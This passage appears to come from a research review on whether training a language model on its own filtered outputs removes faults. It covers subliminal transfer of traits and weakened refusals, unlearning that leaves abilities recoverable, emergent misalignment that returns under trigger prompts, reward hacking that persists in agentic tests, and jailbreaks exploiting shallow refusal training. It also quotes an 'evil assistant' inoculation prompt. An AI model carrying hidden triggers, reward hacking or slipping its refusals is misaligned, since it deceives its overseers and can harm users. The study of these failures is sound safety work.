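Traits can also pass through a text filter when the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text, screened it for animal words and trained the students to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher with a preference for bears. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The screened text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities still included one for the word "bear". When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. Transfer through the probabilities helps explain why filtering the student's text made almost no difference in the earlier experiment with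 a misaligned teacher.

### How much of a fault the student acquires

Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behavior can transfer as well as harmless preferences. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a related fault, a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests, passes to a student. They steered a teacher's activations away from refusal while it answered 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained a student on the answers. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

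τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate),

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. A ratio of 0 means no transfer and 1 means complete transfer.

| Steering | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 τ | Qwen2.5 τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | – | – |
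| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed almost as safe as its control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student got steadily worse. The controls rule out fine-tuning on harmless prompts alone as the cause. However, Konig and colleagues removed only repetitive and failed answers, so the remaining answers may have contained visible signs of the change to the teacher. They also didn't try steering the teacher in a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher weakens the student's refusals. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were degenerate, which makes that result less reliable.

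Abilities also partly transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters reached 97.6% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests got better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than the teacher.

These figures may miss some of what students acquire, because a student can end up with a related trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favorite colors, cities and animals, then measured the change in the student's probability for 30 possible answers in each category. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher whose assigned favorite was emerald raised "green" more than "emerald" in its student. A test for the teacher's exact fault could therefore find nothing even though a related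 fault had grown stronger.

### When a model is its own teacher

None of these studies trained a faulty model on its own filtered outputs. The derivation suggests that training a model on its own unfiltered outputs would, on average, leave its faults in place, because d is zero when the teacher and student are the same model, and so is the extra push. Harmless text from a faulty model might pass the fault to a clean copy of the model, for which d isn't zero, without correcting the model that wrote it.

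Only the filter can then push the model in a consistent direction. Suppose the developers of the flattering assistant add 9,000 recipe requests to their 1,000 business plans and discard every flattering answer. If all the recipe answers pass, the acceptance rate on those prompts is already 100% and can't rise, so on average they don't push the model in any direction. All the correction comes from the business plans. The filter puts no direct pressure on flattery it can't recognize, but the correction may weaken that flattery too if both kinds depend on the same weights.

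Changing the sampling prompt would reintroduce an influence that the filter doesn't control. The owl experiment suggests that this influence can affect the model through answers that show no visible sign of the fault.

By the same reasoning, a faulty model should benefit from training on text from a clean earlier version of itself. The clean version's weights differ from the faulty model's by −d, so even unrelated answers should move the faulty model back toward the clean state, at least while d is small. This may partly explain why cheating fell further in Africa and Mani's experiment when a clean Llama model wrote half of the answers, although those answers may also have differed in visible ways.

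Inspecting the filtered data can't show whether any of this worked. If a filter rejects every answer with visible flattery, the remaining data will look clean whether the assistant flatters in 1% of its answers or 90%. The share of answers the filter rejected is more informative, but it only reflects faults the filter can recognize, on the prompts the developers chose.

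## The same outputs trained into old and new weights

A model trained on filtered data may stop showing a behavior without losing the ability to produce it. Two networks can give nearly identical outputs and still differ in how easily an old ability comes back, depending on the weights each had before training. This matters for filtered self-training because it always starts from the weights that produced the fault.

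### A model that knew Korean and one that never did

The clearest demonstration is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Bruce Lee and colleagues pretrained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. As a clean control, they pretrained a second model of the same design on the English text alone. They call it the oracle because its outputs are what a perfect removal of Korean should produce.

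Next they trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The text came from the web and the oracle supplied the target probabilities, so neither student trained on its own outputs. By the end, the KL divergence between each student and the oracle was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the student that started out bilingual was no better at Korean than the oracle.

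The researchers then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's pretraining. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and tracked the best Korean result at each point. The student with the old weights recovered Korean much faster than the oracle, whichever learning rate they used. The student with new weights learned it at nearly the oracle's speed.

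A second experiment gave the same result. It used models with 300 million weights and replaced Korean with multiplication and division. Its oracle had trained only on addition and subtraction.

In the comparative sense, matching the oracle suppressed Korean in the old network without removing it. However, the student with old weights had also trained on more text overall, which might have helped it learn anything faster. A control pretrained on English and a third language, then matched to the same oracle, would test this explanation. Leftover Korean ability still seems the more likely cause of such a large gap.

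### How equal outputs can hide different weights

A network with only two weights can show the same effect. Let its output be the product ab, where a stands for the old ability and b for the connection that carries it to the output. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.5, so the output is 1.

Training the output toward 0 means reducing the error ½(ab)². The gradient is ab² for a and a²b for b. With small steps, a² and b² therefore shrink by equal amounts, and a² − b² stays at 3.75. Training ends with b at 0 and a still at about 1.94. Both gradients are then zero, so more training of the same kind changes neither weight.

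A new network with a = 0.01 and b = 0 also outputs 0. If we train both toward an output of 1, with steps of size 0.1, the old network takes two steps to pass 0.5 and the new one takes more than 50.

Real networks don't separate an ability from its connection this neatly. But in both cases, training on outputs produces no gradient for anything that has stopped affecting the outputs.

### Unlearning first, then training a new network

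Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues tried replacing it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They used three methods:

- Gradient difference raises the model's error on the unwanted text and lowers it on the rest.
- Entropy maximization trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads the unwanted text.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text toward a random direction.

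These methods need labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and they appear to work well. Entropy maximization raised the bilingual model's error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 in 100 steps, measured as the average negative log-probability per token. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens would score about 12.45. The error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. But the unlearned models regained Korean quickly when fine-tuned.

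The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network by training the network to match the model's probabilities on the original pretraining text. The new networks kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned models did. In some cases they were almost as slow as a model pretrained on filtered data.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The unlearned teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen from 87.5% to 62%. Entropy maximization produced a better teacher, which scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Distillation can remove behaviors that no longer appear in the teacher's outputs, but the student still copies the faults that remain in them.

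### Damaging the old weights part of the way

Training a new network from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights like those that start a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is entirely new. The researchers then repair the damaged copy by distilling the unlearned model into it, usually until it regains 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted tasks.

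More damage made relearning slower but also made repair take more computation. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to that computation. For arithmetic, resistance clearly improved only when α was 0.55 or more. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

Shrinking the weights mattered more than adding noise, and shrinking them without noise (β = 0) could also work. This is surprising because shrinking alone destroys no information. Dividing every weight by 1 − α would restore the unlearned model exactly. So the repair training is probably what overwrites the old ability, and the damage matters because it forces the repair training to rebuild so much of the network.

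The method did less well on a realistic task. WMDP is a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to remove the knowledge tested by the biology and cybersecurity questions. The treated models resisted several kinds of retraining better than models with unlearning alone, but they lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Other methods had a similar tradeoff.

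Larger values of α did far more harm:

| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the model did no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since they used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's pretraining. In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the amount of pretraining data in the Korean case and 20% in the arithmetic case. If those proportions held for Gemma, the repair would need 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford that, but it is far more training than a round of fine-tuning.

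### From abilities to dispositions

The results for Korean and multiplication, which are abilities, may not extend to a disposition such as flattery. The bilingual model learned Korean from a billion tokens, so a network that retains the ability in a hidden form should need much less training to speak it again than a network without it would need to learn it. An assistant that has never flattered anyone may need only a few hundred examples to start, so old weights might give too small an advantage for a relearning test to detect.

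In another respect, the Korean experiment was more thorough than filtered self-training. The students trained on Korean text, where the ability would have appeared, and were given a target probability for every possible next token. Filtered self-training covers only the prompts that developers chose and the answers that the model happened to sample. If the more thorough training left Korean easy to recover, there is little reason to expect filtered self-training to remove a behavior more fully.

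### Why a model's own answers change it little

Filtered outputs also require less change than any other data that passes the same filter. As before, let p be the model's distribution over answers, q the distribution after a strict filter and Z the acceptance rate. Let r be any other distribution that contains only acceptable answers, such as frank business advice written by people. Because p = Zq for every acceptable answer,

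KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − log Z.

The term KL(r‖q) is zero only when r = q, so the model's own filtered answers are closer to what it already does than any other way to stop flattering. Advice from other writers would also differ from the model's in tone, vocabulary and structure, and training on it would have to change those too.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this closeness explains why reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's older abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of training settings, and measured how much its scores fell on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, left those scores almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on fixed answers from an outside source reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the unrelated tests much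 more.

The distance between the trained model's outputs and the original model's on the new task predicted how much the trained model forgot. This distance was a KL divergence averaged over the original model's answers, the reverse of the direction in the formula above. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with a small image network.

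The toy experiment also separated the effect of the training method from the effect of how far training moved the network's outputs. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for any even digit. They worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing outputs and used those labels for ordinary fine-tuning. The network forgot even less about clothing than it did under reinforcement learning.

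In the case of the flattering assistant, business plans correspond to the new task, and its habits with poems or essays correspond to the older abilities. Training on business plans that barely changes the assistant's behavior on other prompts would also barely change its flattery about poems or essays.

### One round of self-training can still cause forgetting

A single round of filtered self-training can still make a model worse at other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers per prompt from a model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them for two passes. They compared this with reinforcement learning and with training on correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how many points the two smallest models lost, on average, on tasks outside the training.

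| Model and training task | Own filtered answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

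Training on the models' own answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in only three of the six cases. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass, which amounts to expert iteration, almost eliminated the forgetting in tests on two Qwen models. This probably helped because training changes the model, so a fixed set of answers soon stops matching what it would write. The derivation above describes where one ideal round of training would leave a model, but repeated passes at a high learning rate can move a real model well past that point.

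Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting, a weaker link than *RL's Razor* found. When they compared the two kinds of fine-tuning, a larger shift in outputs didn't always mean more forgetting.

More recently, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) questioned whether the source of the training data matters much. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they compared ordinary fine-tuning on outside demonstrations with self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct demonstration in its prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways and chose the training settings that gave the best total of new-task gain and retained ability. The table gives the results in percentage points.

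| Task | Gain, outside data | Loss elsewhere, outside data | Gain, self-distillation | Loss elsewhere, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam questions, though it also avoided severe losses over a wider range of learning rates. Joshi and colleagues then repeated the worst case for outside data from *Retaining by Doing*, in which training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge had lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5 points. With different settings, the model learned as much as it did from reinforcement learning and lost essentially nothing on the other tasks.

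So the source of the training data doesn't by itself determine whether a model's older behavior is disturbed. Training on fresh samples from the model makes a small change likely but not certain, and a low learning rate can have the same effect with anyone's text. A team that wants to know how much its training could have disturbed an old fault needs to look at the learning rate as well as the source of the data.

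### What forgetting studies imply about faults

These studies measured abilities and safeguards that developers want to keep, not unwanted tendencies. But the training doesn't distinguish between a model's good and bad older habits, so the same methods could easily preserve faults.

The earlier experiments on faulty models loosely fit this reading, since training on correct answers from outside the model reduced cheating far more than self-distillation did. But the comparison is confounded because the self-distillation teacher often had the same fault as its student.

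Some developers train a model on its own outputs to preserve its existing behavior. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that samples new answers to prompts from earlier tasks, keeps the high-scoring ones and mixes them into the training for a new task. The paper attributes the benefit partly to the model having written the answers itself, not just to their quality. Its evidence is that low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, but this seems to show that self-written answers don't help unless they are also good. The method would also replay any fault that the scoring doesn't penalize, along with the model's abilities.

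Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used a more direct constraint. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts drawn from Wikipedia, which lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on facts it already knew. When they penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot of itself, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

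They also looked for the cause of the forgetting. Training on new facts about invented places with realistic names damaged the model's knowledge of real places. Training on new facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. The researchers conclude that new material interferes with old material when the network represents the two similarly. If this holds for dispositions, training on frank answers about business plans might weaken flattery about business plans but have little effect on flattery that depends on other parts of the network.

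Forgetting can be a form of suppression. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the losses came on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a refusal. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, which suggests some of the knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost. More aggressive training might therefore keep a fault, along with much else, out of a model's answers without removing it from the model.

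### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

Some developers already use a model's filtered outputs to train different weights from the ones that produced them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent on a model for robots, describes the procedure. The team fine-tuned a pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting model then wrote four answers to each question in a large set. The team kept answers with a correct result and coherent reasoning, and favored questions whose accepted answers agreed.

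The team then went back to the pretrained checkpoint and trained it on about a million of these answers, together with other question-and-answer data, to avoid carrying over the narrow range of outputs that the model had developed by the end of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's developers had earlier returned to a base model in a similar way. Neither team was trying to remove a particular fault, but the procedure is directly relevant to removing behaviors.

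The pretrained checkpoint has weights θ₀, and the model after reinforcement learning has weights θ₀ + d. Further training of the later model starts with d in place, including any part of it that has stopped affecting the outputs. Going back to θ₀ discards all of d. It also damages the model more selectively than UNDO, which weakens everything the model has learned, because only what the model learned after the checkpoint needs rebuilding.

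Starting from an earlier checkpoint helps most when the fault arose after that checkpoint, such as a habit of exploiting the grader learned during reinforcement learning. The earlier weights don't contain the fault, so only the training text could pass it on. The text might include an honest answer alongside reasoning about how to pass a test. Tencent's filter checked the reasoning for coherence and rejected shortcuts, so it would have caught some of this.

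Subliminal learning could also transfer the fault, because the model that writes the answers and the model that trains on them both descend from θ₀. Using a randomly initialized student would prevent most of this transfer, but would take roughly as much compute as pretraining.

A fault introduced by fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning is also absent from θ₀, but it can return if the developers reuse that data. Tencent's team included some of its earlier question-and-answer data in the new mixture.

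Restarting does not remove a fault that was already present at the checkpoint. If an assistant learned to flatter from ordinary human writing, θ₀ contains that tendency in full, and the restarted model is in much the same position as the student that began with the bilingual weights. The evidence on forgetting suggests that the new training may barely change it. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers generated during a reinforcement-learning run, the models forgot only slightly more than under reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found no extra forgetting in a similar test. DeepSeek-R1's language mixing may be an example, since its developers suspect that the habit came from the base model.

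Later stages of a pipeline can also undo the benefit. After the restart, Tencent's team ran another stage of reinforcement learning with the same family of rewards as before. If those rewards had encouraged a fault the first time, they could do so again. The team evaluated the finished model on 38 benchmarks of perception, reasoning and planning and on two navigation tasks. These tests measure what the model can do and would not reveal a dormant fault.

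A direct test would need a model deliberately trained to have a fault, and the original model from before that training. Researchers could filter the faulty model's answers, train both models on them, and then compare how quickly further training makes the faulty model relearn the fault and the original model learn it. The control would be a second copy of the original model, trained on its own filtered answers. If the original model trained on the faulty model's answers learned the fault faster than the control, the filter must have missed something in those answers. If only the faulty model learned it faster than the control, the difference would come from its old weights.

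## Whether changed prompts and jailbreaks bring the behavior back

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for a suppressed behavior, since it needs no access to the weights. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on emergent misalignment, and have often found it in models that looked fine on the standard questions. How much they found depends heavily on how the earlier training combined good and bad examples.

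### Benign training after insecure code

The clearest cleanup experiment is in *Conditional misalignment*. Jan Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. Such training also leads models to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned the model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested the model on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, sampling 100 answers to each.

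After training on 10,000 benign examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. The researchers added a system prompt telling it to write its answer inside a Python string, as in a programming task. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common under this prompt but still made up only 0.41% of the total, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

A little of the misaligned behavior therefore survived the benign training. With the coding prompt, about ten of roughly 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, compared with one in a similar number without the prompt. In an earlier study, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when questions evoked programming. The two studies may not have used the same cue, but the benign training evidently removed most of the triggered behavior too.

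Ten answers alone would be weak evidence, but Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which they trained on up to 43,000 benign examples. The pattern also appeared with benign prompts from a second dataset and with other programming cues.

GPT-4.1 wrote the benign answers, so in the GPT-4.1 runs the training text came from the same model before it had learned to write insecure code. That text is close to on-policy data, but in filtered self-training the misaligned version would have written it. Work on subliminal learning suggests that text from a clean earlier version pulls a model back toward its old state. If so, this experiment may overstate what filtered self-training could do.

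Surface features of the data can also make a cleanup look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

### Mixing good and bad examples

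Triggered misalignment was far more common when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with the benign conversations in a single training run. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the mixture contained 20% insecure code and 25.0% when it contained 90%. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% and 43.3% with the prompt and stayed below about 2% without it.

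The order of training probably explains much of the difference from 0.41%. When bad and benign examples are mixed, the model sees bad examples until the end of training, always in a programming context. It can fit all the data by behaving badly in that context and well elsewhere. When the benign examples come second, the later training doesn't reinforce the bad answers, so they can fade even in contexts the benign examples don't cover.

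Non-technical contexts can also trigger misaligned answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) tested whether good answers in the same context would stop that context from triggering misaligned answers. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on bad security, legal or medical advice, with one safe example added for every five bad ones. In some runs, half of the safe examples were copies of the other half with a sentence about the user's situation added. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the user's situation in the same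 field as the bad advice.

| Safe examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a sentence from the bad training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Duplicating half of the safe examples without adding a sentence made almost no difference, so the context mattered more than the amount of data. The safe answers came from an existing dataset, not from the model. The treated models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when asked for advice in the field itself. The researchers designed their method to leave this narrow task unchanged.

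For filtered self-training, this suggests sampling prompts from the situations in which the fault arose, as the coverage limit described earlier already implied.

### Safety training on chat prompts

Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who worked with Anthropic's training pipeline. Models that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. The team then safety-trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

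This safety training was closer to filtered self-training than the GPT-4o cleanup was, because in reinforcement learning a model normally writes its own answers. Reinforcement learning also usually lowers the probability of bad answers directly, which a filter can't do. The gap between chat and agent tasks therefore matters more for judging filtered self-training than the 0.41% figure does. But the gap comes from one set of models, and 70% is the worst result among several tests.

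### Tying a fault to a prompt

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from acquiring a fault. Developers who have to train on flawed data add a prompt that asks for the flaw, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when they use the model. The prompt already makes the flawed answers more likely, so fitting them should require less change to the model's behavior elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has used it to train its Claude models.

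Other prompts can still bring out the fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil-assistant prompt, then tested it with harmless ones. The model gave misaligned answers even when the prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so the prompts alone don't explain the misalignment.

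In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They tested the models with a formatting instruction from the training data. The models almost never called themselves Hitler without the inoculation prompt, but nearly always did with it. In some training runs, even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back.

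Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time without a system prompt and 69% of the time when told to be funny while roleplaying. The request to be funny also brought the persona back in some inoculated models, but inoculation can't be the only reason, since the request raised the rate in models trained without it too.

### When the model writes the bad answers itself

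In most of these experiments, the flawed answers came from a source other than the model being trained. Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a fault would depend less on the inoculation prompt if the model wrote the flawed answers itself. They told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully. A judge then discarded correct answers, refusals and any answer with a hint that it was deliberately wrong.

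They also discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". Training on unfiltered samples would have changed the model very little, so they used this arbitrary rule to make the data differ from the model's normal output. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to 6,000 questions, keeping the same prompt, and fine-tuned a second copy on wrong answers by Qwen3-32B.

This is filtered self-training with a filter that keeps the bad behavior. It therefore tests how easily training on a model's own outputs can teach a bad behavior, and provides little evidence about whether such training can remove one.

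The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to the eight general questions. The last three rows give results under a prompt resembling the classroom requests used in training, and the rows above them give results under the inoculation prompt.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 12.1% | 12.0% |
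| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia, different filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia, longer prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia, longer prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for a class | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Training on their own answers helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but it clearly helped Qwen3-32B only with a different filter, which rejected answers that contained the word "was" or had fewer than 12 words. With that filter, Qwen was misaligned less often after training on its own answers than after training on GPT-4.1's. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's answers being further from Qwen's normal output. But the misalignment rate with GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed between the two filters, and the difference arose because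 the rate with Qwen's own answers fell from 12.0% to 2.3%.

The acceptance rates suggest another explanation. In a sample, the letter rule passed 22% of Qwen's answers and the other filter passed 45%. Measured by −log Z, where Z is the acceptance rate, the letter rule moved the target 1.5 away from Qwen's normal output, compared with 0.8 for the other filter. The self-written data may have been less disruptive when the filter changed it less. This can't fully explain the results, since the letter rule passed 43% of GPT-4.1's answers and GPT-4.1 still ended up at 11.6%. The acceptance rates also don't account for what the judge discarded.

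Another test fits the idea that distance matters. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and grouped them by how likely DeepSeek-V3.1 was to have written them. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek was misaligned 0.2% of the time after training on the most likely answers, 8.7% after training on the second-least likely, and 7.4% after training on the least likely. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% with the most likely answers to 15.8% with the second-least likely.

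Training a model on its own writing does not protect it from misalignment without an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own bad security advice with no classroom framing, 76.8% of its answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 56.3% after training on Qwen's bad advice.

### What makes a prompt act as a trigger

A prompt can bring a fault back even if its wording is quite different from that of the training prompt. For example, "You write secure code" can do this in a model inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what such prompts have in common. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the evil-assistant prompt, then tried a range of system prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers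 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the evil-assistant prompt.

The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began each answer and compared them with its average activations on the training prompts. The closer the match, the more misalignment a prompt tended to produce, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity in the text's meaning, measured with a separate model, gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters, similarity of meaning didn't predict the trait's return, while similarity of activations gave correlations of at least 0.90.

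Kwon and colleagues note that a correlation doesn't show that the matching activations cause the behavior. They also predicted the raw rate of misalignment, without subtracting the original model's rate under the same prompt. Some of their prompts asked outright for bad advice, which could make a clean model misbehave too.

A made-up word might be safer if ordinary words can evoke the training context by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behaved unsafely only when that token was present. They then trained the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. When tested without the token, the model was misaligned 17% of the time on broad tests, compared with 41% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. But prompts similar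 in meaning to the training prompts still raised misalignment, and ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well or better on most measures.

Inoculation may also appear to work because researchers test the model on prompts unlike the ones it trained on. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training prompts unrelated to a trait sometimes suppressed it too, and that varying the wording of an inoculation prompt often weakened the suppression. Their results varied widely across seven setups, with one seed per condition, so they couldn't tell how much of the effect comes from the difference in prompts. The same problem could affect any cleanup study whose test prompts differ from the prompts on which the model learned the fault.

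### Training on good answers under the trigger

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied BCT, the prompt-switching method described earlier, to inoculated versions of three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They sampled 200 answers from each model without a system prompt, added the inoculation prompt to the questions, and trained the model on these question-answer pairs for one pass. In a second version, they filtered out poor answers, which left about 126.

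This experiment comes closer than most to using filtered self-training as a cleanup, because the faulty model wrote its own corrective data. In models trained on dangerous sports advice, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from between 28.9% and 40.4% to nearly zero. Both the filtered and unfiltered versions worked, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the change of prompt. Training on 200 general instruction examples from an outside source helped only partly.

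The improvement also extended to prompts the researchers hadn't trained on. Rewordings of the inoculation prompt and indirect references to it drew misaligned answers at most 4% of the time. Only a general prompt asking for malice still had a notable effect, and only in the models trained on medical or financial advice. A model that never had the fault might also misbehave when told to be evil, so this misalignment didn't necessarily come from the fault.

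The main test used only 40 answers per model and condition. A model with a true misalignment rate of 5% would still give no misaligned answers in a sample of 40 about 13% of the time. The developers also knew the trigger, which they wouldn't if a fault had become tied to an accidental feature of the training data.

### When training changes only the opening

A safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request with a few stock words. Some jailbreaks get the model to begin its answer differently, and it may then comply. This works because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the model's behavior after that point much as it was, which is called shallow alignment.

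*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to Qi and colleagues and offers an explanation. Even before safety training, a model that has started a refusal tends to continue it, so the later words are already likely and training can do little to make them more so.

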